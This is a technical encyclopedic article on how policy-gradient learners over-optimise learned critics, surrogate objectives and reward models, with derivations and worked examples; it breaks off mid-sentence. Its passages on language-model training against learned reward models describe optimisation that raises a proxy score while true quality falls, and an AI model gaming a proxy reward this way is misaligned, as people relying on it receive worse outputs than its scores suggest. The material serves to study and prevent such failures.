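# Over-optimisation of learned critics and surrogate objectives in policy-gradient reinforcement learning

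## What do a critic and a surrogate objective stand in for?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from the numerical rewards that follow its actions. Policy-gradient methods are a family of reinforcement learning algorithms that adjust the agent's decision rule in small steps, each in the direction that appears to bring more reward. Engineers use them to train simulated robots and large language models. The reward that a decision rule actually earns over the long run is hard to measure, so in practice the algorithm tries to increase an estimate of it. Over-optimisation occurs when the estimate keeps rising after the actual long-run reward has stopped rising or begun to fall.

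### The true return and its gradient

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, for which Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, give compact definitions. At each time step $t$ the agent observes a state $s_t$ (for a walking robot, the positions and speeds of its joints), takes an action $a_t$ (the torques on those joints), receives a reward $r_t$ and moves to a new state. The policy $\pi_\theta$ gives the probability of each action in each state, where $\theta$ stands for adjustable parameters, typically the weights of a neural network. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The true return of the policy is the expected discounted sum of its rewards:

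$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

The expectation runs over everything that chance decides, i.e. the starting state, the policy's own random choices and the responses of the environment.

To improve the policy, the learner needs the slope of $J$ with respect to $\theta$. The policy gradient theorem, which Sutton, McAllester and colleagues proved in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, supplies it. In the discounted case it reads:

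$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\;Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes the action taken more likely. $Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)$ is the expected return after taking that action and following the policy from then on, and it sets how strongly the update pushes in that direction. The weight $\gamma^t$ makes later decisions count for less, and the expectation averages over episodes that the current policy generates. Changing the policy also changes which states the agent visits, but the formula has no term for that effect. This makes the theorem practical, because the agent can estimate the gradient from its own episodes without knowing how the environment works.

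Nota and Thomas reviewed eight widely used algorithms and found that the implementations omit the formula's explicit weight $\gamma^t$, which only one of the eight original papers acknowledged. They proved that the plain version of the update, without this weight, need not be the gradient of any function. They also built a small task in which exact updates, with no sampling noise or critic error, drive the policy towards the worst possible return. The task is contrived (it sets $\gamma$ to 0), but it shows that a falling true return does not by itself prove that the critic is bad.

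### Why learners use a critic

The learner does not know $Q^\pi$, so REINFORCE, an early algorithm by Ronald Williams, substitutes the return observed after each action. This return is correct on average but very noisy in any single case. A robot may place its foot well at step 10 and fall over at step 200 for an unrelated reason, and the low return then counts against the good foot placement. The noise grows with the length of the task because the effect of one action mixes with the effects of the actions before and after it, as Schulman, Moritz and colleagues explain in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015).

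*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) measured how noisy gradient estimates are in practice. On a simulated humanoid robot, it compared estimates from about 2,000 state-action pairs, the usual amount per update, with a reference gradient from ten million pairs. The estimates correlated poorly with the reference, and sometimes not at all or negatively, but the policies still improved.

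Two functions help reduce the noise. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted return from state $s$ under the policy, and the action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after first taking action $a$ in that state. Their difference is the advantage, $A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$, which is positive when an action is better than the policy's average behaviour in that state. The learner can use $A^\pi$ in place of $Q^\pi$ in the theorem, which removes much of the variance. The expected gradient stays the same because $V^\pi(s)$ depends only on the state and the action probabilities in each state sum to one.

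A critic is a learned approximation of $V^\pi$ or $Q^\pi$, usually a second neural network trained alongside the policy, which is called the actor. In experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, agents trained without a baseline of this kind ended with almost ten times less reward than agents that had one.

The critic itself needs training targets. One option is to wait for the episode to end and use the observed return, which engineers call a Monte Carlo target. The other is bootstrapping, where the target consists of one real reward plus the critic's own prediction for the next state:

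$$y_t = r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

Liu explains in the course notes *Actor-Critic Methods* that bootstrapped targets vary less but are biased whenever the prediction inside them is wrong. If $V(s_{t+1})$ is too high by 10 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the target for $s_t$ is too high by 9, and the error spreads backwards from state to state. Schulman and colleagues regard bias as the worse problem, because more samples average out noise, whereas a biased learner can settle on a poor policy even with unlimited data. Their generalised advantage estimator has a parameter, $\lambda$, that trades bias against variance. At $\lambda=1$ it uses the full observed return, and the critic's accuracy affects only the variance. At $\lambda=0$ it uses a single reward and relies on the critic for the rest.

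Algorithms also differ in where their data comes from. On-policy learning uses episodes from the current policy, as the theorem requires. Off-policy learning uses episodes from other or older policies, typically drawn at random from a store of past transitions called a replay buffer. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) places the common algorithms on a scale from on-policy to off-policy. REINFORCE discards each batch after one update. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) takes several passes over a batch, correcting for the change in action probabilities, and then discards it. Replay methods keep reusing old experience and so need far less interaction with the environment, but the critic must then evaluate the current actor using data from earlier actors.

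### Two ways to use a critic

A critic can help weight sampled actions, as in advantage actor-critic (A2C) and PPO, where only actions the agent took receive a weight. The algorithm estimates each action's advantage from the critic and the rewards that followed. The update then makes the action more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Alternatively, the learner can differentiate through the critic. This is the method of deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues introduced in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015) for tasks where actions are continuous quantities such as torques. The actor $\mu_\theta$ outputs one definite action per state, and the update follows the chain rule:

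$$\nabla_\theta J\approx\mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}\,\nabla_\theta\mu_\theta(s)\Big]$$

The first factor is the slope of the critic with respect to the action, and the second is how the action changes with the actor's parameters. Suppose a driving policy steers 3 degrees to the left in a bend, and the critic's output rises with the steering angle at that point. The update then increases the angle, whether or not any car in the data has steered that far. Rewards affect this actor only through the critic. Twin delayed DDPG (TD3) uses the same scheme with two critics. Soft actor-critic (SAC) uses it with a stochastic policy and a bonus for varied actions.

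Wen, Kumar and colleagues (2021) make a closely related distinction in *Characterizing the Gap Between Actor-Critic and Policy Gradient*. A2C derives the gradient of the true return and then inserts the critic, while SAC inserts the critic into the objective and then differentiates it. Neither approach gives the true policy gradient unless the critic meets strict conditions, and Wen and colleagues note that real critics can be highly inaccurate, partly because training moves on before they have converged. Exposure to critic error differs, however. Liu points out that with a deterministic actor, an overestimate for actions close to the current one directly affects the update.

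### Four substitutes for the true return

The word "proxy" covers several different objects in this literature, and they go wrong for different reasons.

A critic replaces the sum of future rewards with a prediction and leaves the reward function and the environment unchanged. Its errors come from finite data, the limits of the network, bootstrapping, and delay, because the policy keeps changing before the critic can fully adjust. A critic can fit its training targets well and still predict the true values poorly. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, Ilyas and colleagues found that the value network closely fitted its targets, which contained its own earlier predictions, even on held-out data, but missed the true values by about 50%.

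A surrogate objective stands in for the performance of a new policy when the available data come from an old one. It scores the new policy's actions by their advantages under the old policy, in the states that the old policy visited. Even with perfect advantages this is an approximation, because the new policy will reach other states. The error is small for small policy changes and grows with larger ones, which is why trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and PPO are designed to keep each change small. In practice the advantages are estimated with a critic, so the critic's errors also affect the surrogate.

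With a learned reward model, the substitution happens earlier, in the reward itself. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, so developers train a model on human comparisons between pairs of answers and use its score as the reward. Where the comparisons are few or unrepresentative, the score departs from what people would prefer. Even a perfectly accurate critic would not correct this, because it would predict returns based on that score.

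The fourth substitute is a learned model of the environment, often called a world model. An agent may fit this model to its stored observations, actions and rewards, alongside a policy and a value function (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). It can then train the policy on simulated episodes. Each simulated step starts from the previous step's output, so small prediction errors compound over a long episode, and the policy may collect reward in situations that could not occur in reality.

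One system can contain several of these stand-ins at once. When a developer trains a language model with PPO against a reward model, the reward is a learned score, the critic predicts the sum of those scores, and the surrogate objective extends the critic's estimates to a policy that has not yet produced any data. If something goes wrong, a rising training curve is not enough to identify which of the three is at fault.

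### The return gap and how to measure it

The estimated return is the figure that a critic or surrogate objective assigns to a policy. The return gap is the estimated return minus the true return. A small invented training run shows how the gap relates to over-optimisation:

| Stage of training | Estimated return | True return | Return gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Middle | 15 | 12 | 3 |
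| End | 20 | 8 | 12 |

Between the start and the middle, the estimate rises by 5 but the true return rises by only 2, so the estimate is already too optimistic. The policy still improves, so stopping at the start would be a mistake. Over-optimisation begins after the middle, when the estimate rises by another 5 and the true return falls by 4. An engineer who selects the policy with the highest estimate would therefore choose the last one, which has the lowest true return of the three.

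Usage of the term "over-optimisation" varies slightly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reserves it for the regime in which more proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward. For most practical purposes, the term also covers a plateau, where the estimate rises but the true return stays flat, because the extra optimisation is wasted and the estimate is no longer informative.

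One can measure the gap by running the policy. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) did this for DDPG in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, using two simulated walking robots over a million training steps. At intervals, they averaged the critic's value over 10,000 states, then ran the current policy for 1,000 episodes from states in the replay buffer and averaged the discounted returns. The critic's average was clearly higher than the average measured return. The comparison is fair only if both sides use the same policy, discount factor and kind of starting state. For SAC, whose critic includes the bonus for varied behaviour, the measured return must include that bonus too. With 1,000 independent episodes, the standard error of the average measured return is about 3% of the standard deviation across episodes.

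Checking a learned reward model requires scoring the policy's outputs by the standard that the model imitates, because adding up the model's own scores reproduces its mistakes. Human judgement is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. They could then track both scores throughout optimisation. As optimisation against the proxy continued, the large model's score first rose and later fell.

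### Inaccurate critics and exploited critics

A return gap shows that the critic is wrong about the current policy, but not that the error does any harm. If a critic overestimates every action in every state by 5, the gap is 5, but the differences between actions are still correct, so the actor improves as it would with a perfect critic. More generally, Sutton and colleagues point out that a critic needs to get the relative values of actions right within each state, not their absolute level. This helps to explain why the agents of Ilyas and colleagues learned with value estimates that were off by half, and why Lillicrap and colleagues still obtained good policies on harder tasks where DDPG's return estimates were worse. A gap of zero doesn't show that the critic is right either, since overestimates for some actions can cancel underestimates for others.

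Critic errors do harm when training selects for them. An estimate can be high because the return is high or because the critic has overestimated it, and gradient ascent responds the same way to both. The actor therefore tends to shift towards actions that the critic overrates. Saying that the actor "exploits" the critic does not imply intent. Fujimoto and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a poor critic gives a poor action a high value and the next policy update reinforces that action.

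One can look for the difference by measuring the critic's error on actions from the current actor and on actions from a policy that this critic did not influence. Similar errors on both sets suggest that the critic is merely inaccurate. If the errors scatter around zero for the other policy but tend to be overestimates for the actor, this suggests that the actor has moved towards actions whose value the critic overestimates.

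The true return can keep rising under this kind of selection. Gao and colleagues consider the simplest case, a proxy that equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. If the noise has the same variance as the true reward, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of true reward on average, so the true reward keeps rising even as the gap between the two widens. In their experiments the true reward eventually declined, so they conclude that the errors of real reward models must differ from this simple case.

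## How does an error in the critic change the policy gradient?

An error in the critic does harm only through its effect on the gradient, and one can derive that effect exactly.

### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

Write the critic's output as the true action value plus an error, $\hat Q(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)+e(s,a)$. Putting $\hat Q$ into the policy gradient theorem in place of $Q^\pi$ gives the true gradient plus an extra term:

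$$b(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\;e(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

This term is the bias. It is an expected value, so collecting more episodes with the same critic does not shrink it.

Now consider a single state. Since $\pi_\theta\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta=\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta$, the state contributes $\sum_a \nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,e(s,a)$ to the bias. Suppose the error is the same for every action, so that $e(s,a)=c(s)$. Then $c(s)$ comes out of the sum:

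$$\sum_a \nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,c(s)=c(s)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=c(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

The action probabilities always add up to one, so their changes add up to zero. This is also why a learner can use $A^\pi$ in place of $Q^\pi$.

If the critic's error differs between actions, it does not factor out of the sum over actions and generally biases the gradient. The bias in a state is the covariance between the error and $\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta$, with actions drawn from the policy. An error therefore biases the gradient to the extent that it correlates with a change the policy can make to its action probabilities.

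### An error that reverses the update

The smallest useful example has one state and two actions, whose true values are 1 and 0. A softmax policy turns two adjustable numbers, the logits $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, into probabilities by $\pi_1=e^{\theta_1}/(e^{\theta_1}+e^{\theta_2})$ and $\pi_2=1-\pi_1$. When the logits are equal, each action has probability 0.5. Raising $\theta_1$ then increases $\pi_1$ at the rate $\pi_1\pi_2=0.25$ and decreases $\pi_2$ at the same rate, so the policy gradient with respect to $\theta_1$ is 0.25 times the first action's value minus the second's.

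| Values from the critic | Largest error | Gradient on the first logit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the true values | 0 | +0.25 |
| (101, 100) | 100 | +0.25 |
| (3, 0) | 2 | +0.75 |
| (1, 0.9) | 0.9 | +0.025 |
| (1, 1.5) | 1.5 | −0.125 |

A critic that overestimates every action's value by 100 still gives exactly the right update. The critic with values (1, 1.5) is correct for the first action but 1.5 too high for the second, which adds a bias of −0.375 to the true gradient of +0.25. The resulting gradient is −0.125, so the actor makes the better action less likely.

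If the critic stays fixed and the actor keeps maximising its estimates, the estimated return rises from 1.25 towards 1.5 while the true return falls from 0.5 towards 0, which is about the simplest form of over-optimisation.

The update reverses when the critic overrates the worse action, relative to the better one, by more than the true difference between their values. Here that difference is 1. In a long task, a single action often changes the return only slightly. If the two actions differ by 0.1 and the return is about 100, overrating the worse action by 0.2% of the return, relative to the better one, is enough to reverse the update.

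A real policy has many parameters and shares them across states, so the biased gradient may be wrong in some directions and right in others. A small enough step still increases the true return if the biased gradient is less than 90 degrees from the true one. *All-Action Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) derives the expected progress of gradient ascent with an approximate critic and finds that bias can speed up or slow down convergence, depending on whether it points with or against the true gradient. Row (3, 0) in the table is a case where bias helps. The same analysis guarantees improvement in expectation if the bias is small compared with the true gradient.

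A critic that meets this condition early in training can fail it later, because the true gradient shrinks towards zero near a local optimum while the critic's error may not. The actor settles where the true gradient and the bias from the critic's error cancel, which is generally not where the true return peaks.

### Bias in generalised advantage estimation

A2C and PPO usually learn the state value $V$ instead of $Q$. Errors in $V$ can still change the policy gradient, because the advantage estimate uses $V$ at later states and the action influences which states come later. The error at the current state cancels because it doesn't depend on the action.

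The building block is the temporal-difference error (TD error), the bootstrapped target minus the critic's value for the current state:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

The generalised advantage estimator of Schulman and colleagues adds these up with shrinking weights:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{\infty}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

To find its bias, set $V=V^\pi+e$, where $e(s)$ is the critic's error in state $s$. Each $\delta_{t+l}$ then equals its correct value plus $\gamma e(s_{t+l+1})-e(s_{t+l})$. The error at a given later state appears twice in the sum, once as the end of one step with weight $\gamma(\gamma\lambda)^l$ and once as the start of the following step with weight $-(\gamma\lambda)^{l+1}$. Adding the two leaves $\gamma(1-\lambda)(\gamma\lambda)^l$. The correct TD errors average to the true advantage at $l=0$ and to zero afterwards, so:

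$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A_t\mid s_t,a_t]=A^\pi(s_t,a_t)-e(s_t)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{l=0}^{\infty}\gamma(1-\lambda)(\gamma\lambda)^l\,e(s_{t+l+1})\,\Big|\,s_t,a_t\Big]$$

The term $-e(s_t)$ depends only on the current state and cancels. The last term introduces bias because it depends on the action, which affects the later states. At $\lambda=1$ the factor $1-\lambda$ is zero, so there is no bias, however bad the critic is. At $\lambda=0$ the term reduces to $\gamma$ times the expected error at the next state.

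Between these extremes, the size of the bias depends on how long the action's effect on the error lasts. Suppose one action leads to states that the critic overrates by 10 and the alternative leads to states that it values correctly, with $\gamma=0.99$ and an episode that never ends. The table shows how much the estimator overrates the first action relative to the second.

| $\lambda$ | Only the next state is overrated | Every later state is overrated |
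|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 8.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

A value such as 0.95 removes most of the damage from a brief error, but it does little when an action moves the agent into a whole region that the critic overrates.

Setting $\lambda=1$ increases variance, and Schulman and colleagues explain why a lower $\lambda$ can be a good trade-off. With a perfect critic, the whole effect of an action appears in the first TD error and later ones add only noise, so nothing is lost by giving them less weight. With an imperfect critic, part of the effect appears in later TD errors, and the estimator gives little weight to those more than about $1/(1-\gamma\lambda)$ steps after the action, which is 17 steps for $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda=0.95$.

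In Schulman and colleagues' experiments, values of $\lambda$ close to but below 1 tended to work best. On cart-pole, where a moving cart has to balance a pole, learning was fastest with $\lambda$ between 0.92 and 0.98, averaged over 21 random seeds. For a simulated two-legged robot the best range was 0.96 to 0.99. When the robot had to stand up from the floor, 0.96 and 1 did about equally well. They found the bias at $\lambda=0$ "prohibitively large", and expected similar trouble with a critic for $Q$, which has no equivalent of $\lambda$ to raise. They acknowledged that methods such as DDPG, which rely on one-step estimates, can work when well tuned, though on control problems with fewer dimensions. The experiments compared final performance and learning speed but did not measure the bias itself, and the relation between value error and gradient error was left as an open question.

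Setting $\lambda=1$ removes the bias only under two conditions, both easy to break. The first is that the sampled rewards run to the end of the episode. If the learner cuts the data off after $k$ steps and uses the critic to estimate the rest of the return, an error of $\gamma^k e(s_{t+k})$ remains. At $\gamma=0.99$, the weight $\gamma^k$ is 0.82 after 20 steps and 0.13 after 200.

The other condition is that $V$ must not depend on the actions it is used to evaluate. Schulman and colleagues therefore update the policy before refitting the critic to the same batch. If they refitted the critic first and it fit the batch perfectly, every TD error would be zero, and so would the estimated gradient.

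If the developer cares about the undiscounted sum of rewards, a discount factor $\gamma<1$ biases the gradient even with a perfect critic. Schulman and colleagues found that the best $\lambda$ was much lower than the best $\gamma$, probably because lowering $\lambda$ adds less bias than lowering $\gamma$ when the critic is reasonably accurate.

### When the actor follows the critic's slope

In DDPG and TD3, which differentiate through the critic, replacing $Q^\pi$ by $Q^\pi+e$ changes the update by

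$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_a e(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}\,\nabla_\theta\mu_\theta(s)\Big]$$

Here the error affects the gradient only through its slope with respect to the action. An error that is constant across actions therefore drops out, as before, but a very small error can have a very large slope.

A small error in a critic's values can produce a large error in the slope that the actor follows. Suppose that in a single state the true value of action $a$ is $Q(a)=-a^2$, so the best action is 0, and the critic's error is $0.01\sin(1000a)$. The critic is never wrong by more than 0.01, so it would do very well on any test of value accuracy. But its slope is $-2a+10\cos(1000a)$, which differs from the true slope by up to 10. At $a=0.5$ the true slope is −1, so the actor should reduce $a$. Within 0.0063 of that point, however, the critic's slope ranges from about −11 to +9. An actor that takes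 small enough steps stops at a nearby local maximum of the critic and stays near 0.5, where the true value is about −0.25.

Choosing the action with the highest critic value would have worked well, because with errors of at most 0.01, that action's true value is within 0.02 of the best. Accurate values are therefore enough for picking a near-best action from the whole range, but not for gradient ascent on the critic.

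A random policy would also have helped. If the policy draws its actions from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01, the ripples average out, and the error's effect on the exact gradient is multiplied by about $e^{-50}$. Averaging over many states also gives a deterministic actor some protection, provided the slope errors in different states don't all push the shared parameters the same way. Neither kind of averaging helps against a broad error, such as a critic's estimate that keeps rising as the steering angle grows.

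The sine wave is an extreme case, and a trained network may be much smoother, but the training data do not guarantee that its slopes are accurate. *Compatible Gradient Approximations for Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2024) points out that for any finite set of samples, there is a function that fits every value exactly but has arbitrarily different gradients at those points. It describes the question of whether accurate values bring accurate slopes in current methods as an open problem. In a continuous task, the agent rarely visits exactly the same state twice, so the data seldom show the returns of two different actions from the same state. The slope therefore depends largely on how the network interpolates between samples.

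### Compatible function approximation

Sutton and colleagues prove that a critic $f_w(s,a)$ with parameters $w$ can be wrong and still give the exact policy gradient if it meets two conditions.

The critic must first have converged to a point where changing $w$ slightly no longer reduces its squared error, measured on the states and actions of the current policy:

$$\sum_s d^\pi(s)\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\big[Q^\pi(s,a)-f_w(s,a)\big]\,\nabla_w f_w(s,a)=0$$

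Here $d^\pi(s)$ is the discounted frequency with which the policy visits state $s$. The critic must also be compatible with the policy, in the sense that

$$\nabla_w f_w(s,a)=\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

The proof substitutes the compatibility condition into the convergence condition. This turns the left-hand side into the bias formula, up to sign, so the bias is zero. Geometrically, the critic's remaining error is at right angles to every direction in which the policy can move when its parameters change. *Approximation Benefits of Policy Gradient Methods with Aggregated States* (2020) states the result in this form.

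A compatible critic can be wrong in every state and still give the correct policy gradient. Suppose a policy has a single parameter, the logit of action 1 relative to action 2, and uses it in two equally common states. Action 1 is better by 1 in state A and worse by 0.4 in state B. When both actions are equally likely, the true gradient is 0.25 times the average difference of 0.3, or 0.075. The compatible critic also has a single weight, so it must assign the same difference to both states, and least squares gives 0.3. This value understates the advantage of action 1 in state A and ranks the wrong action higher in state B, yet the resulting gradient is also 0.075. The policy cannot treat the two states differently, so a critic that distinguished them correctly would give the same update.

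Konda and Tsitsiklis, in *On Actor-Critic Algorithms*, independently reached the same insight for problems that minimise average cost per step. The true $Q$ function may need a separate number for every state-action pair, but the gradient depends on it only through its projection onto the span of the functions $\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta$, one for each actor parameter. The critic therefore needs to learn only this projection. Its features must include these functions but can include others, which Konda and Tsitsiklis recommend adding when the required functions are nearly zero or nearly duplicate one another.

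They also proved convergence for critics that learn alongside the actor, if the actor's steps become small relative to the critic's. With a critic that learns from full returns, the gradient comes arbitrarily close to zero again and again, as expected near a local optimum. With a bootstrapping critic, they proved only that the gradient keeps returning below any chosen tolerance if $\lambda$ is close enough to 1. Even a compatible critic therefore biases the gradient somewhat when it learns from its own predictions.

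Deep critics fail the conditions in several ways:

- **Form.** The compatibility condition fixes the critic's features, and those features change whenever the policy changes. Sutton and colleagues mention a remark by Tsitsiklis that a critic linear in these features may be the only kind that qualifies. A neural network that learns its own features does not.
- **Convergence.** The actor usually moves again before the critic reaches the required minimum.
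- **Data and targets.** The theorem needs errors weighted by the current policy's behaviour and unbiased estimates of the return. Replay buffers supply older behaviour, and bootstrapping supplies biased targets.

A developer could build a compatible critic on purpose, but few do, for good reasons. It needs as many weights as the actor, which can mean millions or more. Its values average to zero in every state, so it represents advantages and can't provide the next-state value needed for bootstrapping. Schulman and colleagues also object that the theory doesn't address how to use the order of events in time to improve advantage estimates, which is the source of much of the practical gain.

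A compatible critic fitted by least squares to a batch of observed returns must, by the fitting equations, give exactly the same gradient on that batch as the raw returns. The critic therefore reduces noise only if it carries over information from earlier data. Konda and Tsitsiklis similarly observe that resetting their critic at the start of each episode gives a method close to REINFORCE.

The conditions are sufficient for an exact gradient, but a critic that violates them may still introduce only a small bias. Experiments are needed to measure the effect of violating them.

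### Training runs with imperfect critics

Parisi, Tangkaratt and colleagues tested this in *TD-Regularized Actor-Critic Methods* on a linear-quadratic regulator. In this problem, the next state is a linear function of the current state and action plus noise, and the reward penalises the squares of the state and action. The true $Q$ is a known quadratic function, so one can compare the critic with it directly. They gave the critic linear, quadratic and cubic features, which are not compatible with the policy.

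The deterministic policy gradient algorithm (DPG), the simpler predecessor of DDPG, diverged in 24 of 50 runs, while TD3 diverged in 2. The average squared TD error was more than twice as large when computed with the true $Q$ as when computed with the critic's estimates. Parisi and colleagues then added a penalty to the actor's objective that grows with the critic's squared TD error. This penalty discourages policies for which the critic's estimates are inconsistent with each other. With it, neither algorithm diverged, and DPG found the optimal policy in every run.

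This is good evidence that critic error caused many of the failures, because the penalty targets that error and the critic kept the same features. It is weaker evidence about compatibility, because the critic already had the quadratic features it needed to represent the differences between actions correctly. The trouble was that it had not yet learned the right weights and could overfit with the cubic features. Noise alone can also make a run diverge on this task, since a slightly wrong policy can make the whole system unstable. REINFORCE, which has no critic and so no critic bias, diverged in 13 of 50 runs when it used one episode per update.

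Wen and colleagues derived an exact expression for what is missing from the actor's update. Their starting point is the critic's residual, which is the expected TD error for a given state and action:

$$\delta(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat Q(s',a')\big]-\hat Q(s,a)$$

The true value minus the critic's value is the expected discounted sum of the residuals along the policy's future path. Small residuals can therefore add up to a large error. If every residual is 0.1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the critic is too low by 10 everywhere. This error is harmless because it is the same for all actions, but if the residuals after two actions had opposite signs, the resulting errors would not cancel when the actions were compared.

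For an algorithm such as A2C, the difference between the true gradient and the actor's update is itself a policy gradient, with the residual as the reward at each step and the critic held fixed. Adding this correction steers the policy towards states and actions where the residual is positive, meaning that the critic's value is below its own one-step target, and away from those where the residual is negative. For an algorithm such as SAC, the correction also includes the way the residual changes with the policy.

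A possible remedy is to train a second critic to predict the discounted sum of residuals and add its gradient to the actor's update. Wen and colleagues called this method Residual Actor-Critic and first tried it on a small grid world with a separate table entry for every state and action. The sum of the two critics tracked the true return better than the first critic alone. The uncorrected A2C-style version reached a similar final return but needed over 150,000 more environment steps.

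They then added the correction to SAC on three continuous control tasks. Corrected SAC learned faster than standard SAC on all three, and faster than a version of SAC that trained its critic ten times per actor update. That version clearly beat standard SAC, which uses one critic update per actor update, so part of the bias in ordinary training comes from updating the actor before the critic has adjusted to the current policy.

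These comparisons use three runs per method in the grid world and five in the control tasks. The second critic is also learned and has errors, and it needed limits on the size of the residuals to train stably. A related method, derived by treating actor and critic as players in a game, gives the exact gradient in theory if the critic has a separate entry for every state and action. On the continuous tasks, where the critic does not have separate entries, the method performed about as well as plain SAC.

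### Training the critic for an accurate gradient

Standard critic training minimises squared value error, or a bootstrapped version of it, which can favour a critic that gives a worse policy gradient. In the two-action example, the critic with values (1, 1.5) has a mean squared error of about 1.1 but reverses the update. Minimising squared error would select it over the critic with values (101, 100), which gives the correct gradient but has a mean squared error of 10,000.

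For deterministic policies, the bias formula suggests minimising the slope of the critic's error with respect to the action, rather than the error itself. The size of the bias cannot exceed the average of $\|\nabla_\theta\mu_\theta(s)\|\,\|\nabla_a e(s,a)\|$, so a critic with small slope errors guarantees a small bias, even if its values are far off. *Compatible Gradient Approximations for Actor-Critic Algorithms* notes that earlier work linked the failure of deterministic policy gradients to the slope of the critic's error and argued for minimising it.

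Nobody can observe the true slope, however. *How to Learn a Useful Critic?* (D'Oro and Jaśkowski, 2020) instead introduces MAGE, an algorithm that trains the critic to reduce the size of the TD error's slope with respect to the action. Computing this slope requires knowing how a small change in the action would change the next state and the reward, and recorded transitions do not contain that information. MAGE therefore learns a differentiable model of the environment and computes the slope through it. This replaces some of the critic's error with the model's error, so the benefit depends on how accurately the model predicts the effects of small changes in the action.

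Vaswani and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Aware Actor-Critic with Function Approximation and Theoretical Guarantees*, derive the actor and critic losses from one joint objective, so that the critic's loss penalises errors according to their effect on the policy update. They state conditions under which each update improves the policy, whatever form the actor and critic take, and prove that their critic loss can do better than squared error on simple bandit problems (tasks with a single decision and no later states). Their experiments also use simple problems, so they don't show how much the approach would help with large networks.

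## Why does maximising a noisy critic inflate its estimates?

A critic can be right on average over all actions and still overestimate the action the learner chooses. The learner chooses an action because its estimate is high, and a high estimate is more likely than a low one to contain a positive error.

### The maximum of several noisy estimates

Suppose three investments are each worth exactly zero. An analyst estimates each value with an independent, normally distributed error of mean zero and standard deviation one. Every estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three is 0.85 on average, so an investor who picks that investment should expect it to be worth 0.85 less than its estimate. The example comes from *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), a decision analysis paper that named the effect.

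The effect is largest when the options are equally good. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give the figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced:

| Distance between neighbouring true values | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original paper reported a disappointment of only 0.22 at distance 1 because of a simulation error. The corrected figures fall much more slowly with distance. At distance 1, the investor usually picks the right option but still overestimates its value by more than half a standard deviation.

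In reinforcement learning, the effect is easiest to see in Q-learning, an algorithm that has a critic but no separate actor. In each state it rates every action and prefers the one with the highest value. Its training target contains the same maximum:

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}\hat Q(s',a')$$

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how the errors that a neural network or another approximator adds to $\hat Q$ bias the target. If $n$ actions are equally good and their errors are independent and uniformly distributed between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, the target is too high by $\gamma\varepsilon\frac{n-1}{n+1}$ on average.

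With ten actions and $\varepsilon=1$, each estimate's error lies between −1 and 1. The highest of ten independent uniform random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 10/11. Rescaling the range to −1 to 1 turns this into $2\times\frac{10}{11}-1=\frac{9}{11}$, or about 0.82. The highest estimate therefore exceeds the actions' shared true value by about 0.82 on average, even though the errors average zero.

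Bootstrapping makes this much worse. Each update, or backup, passes the bias of the next state's value to the current state and adds the excess from a new maximum. If $b_k$ is the bias after $k$ backups, then

$$b_{k+1}=\gamma\Big(b_k+\frac{9}{11}\Big)$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, the bias rises to about 51 after 100 backups and settles at $\frac{0.99}{0.01}\times\frac{9}{11}=81$. No single error is ever larger than 1.

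This is an extreme case, and it rests on several assumptions:

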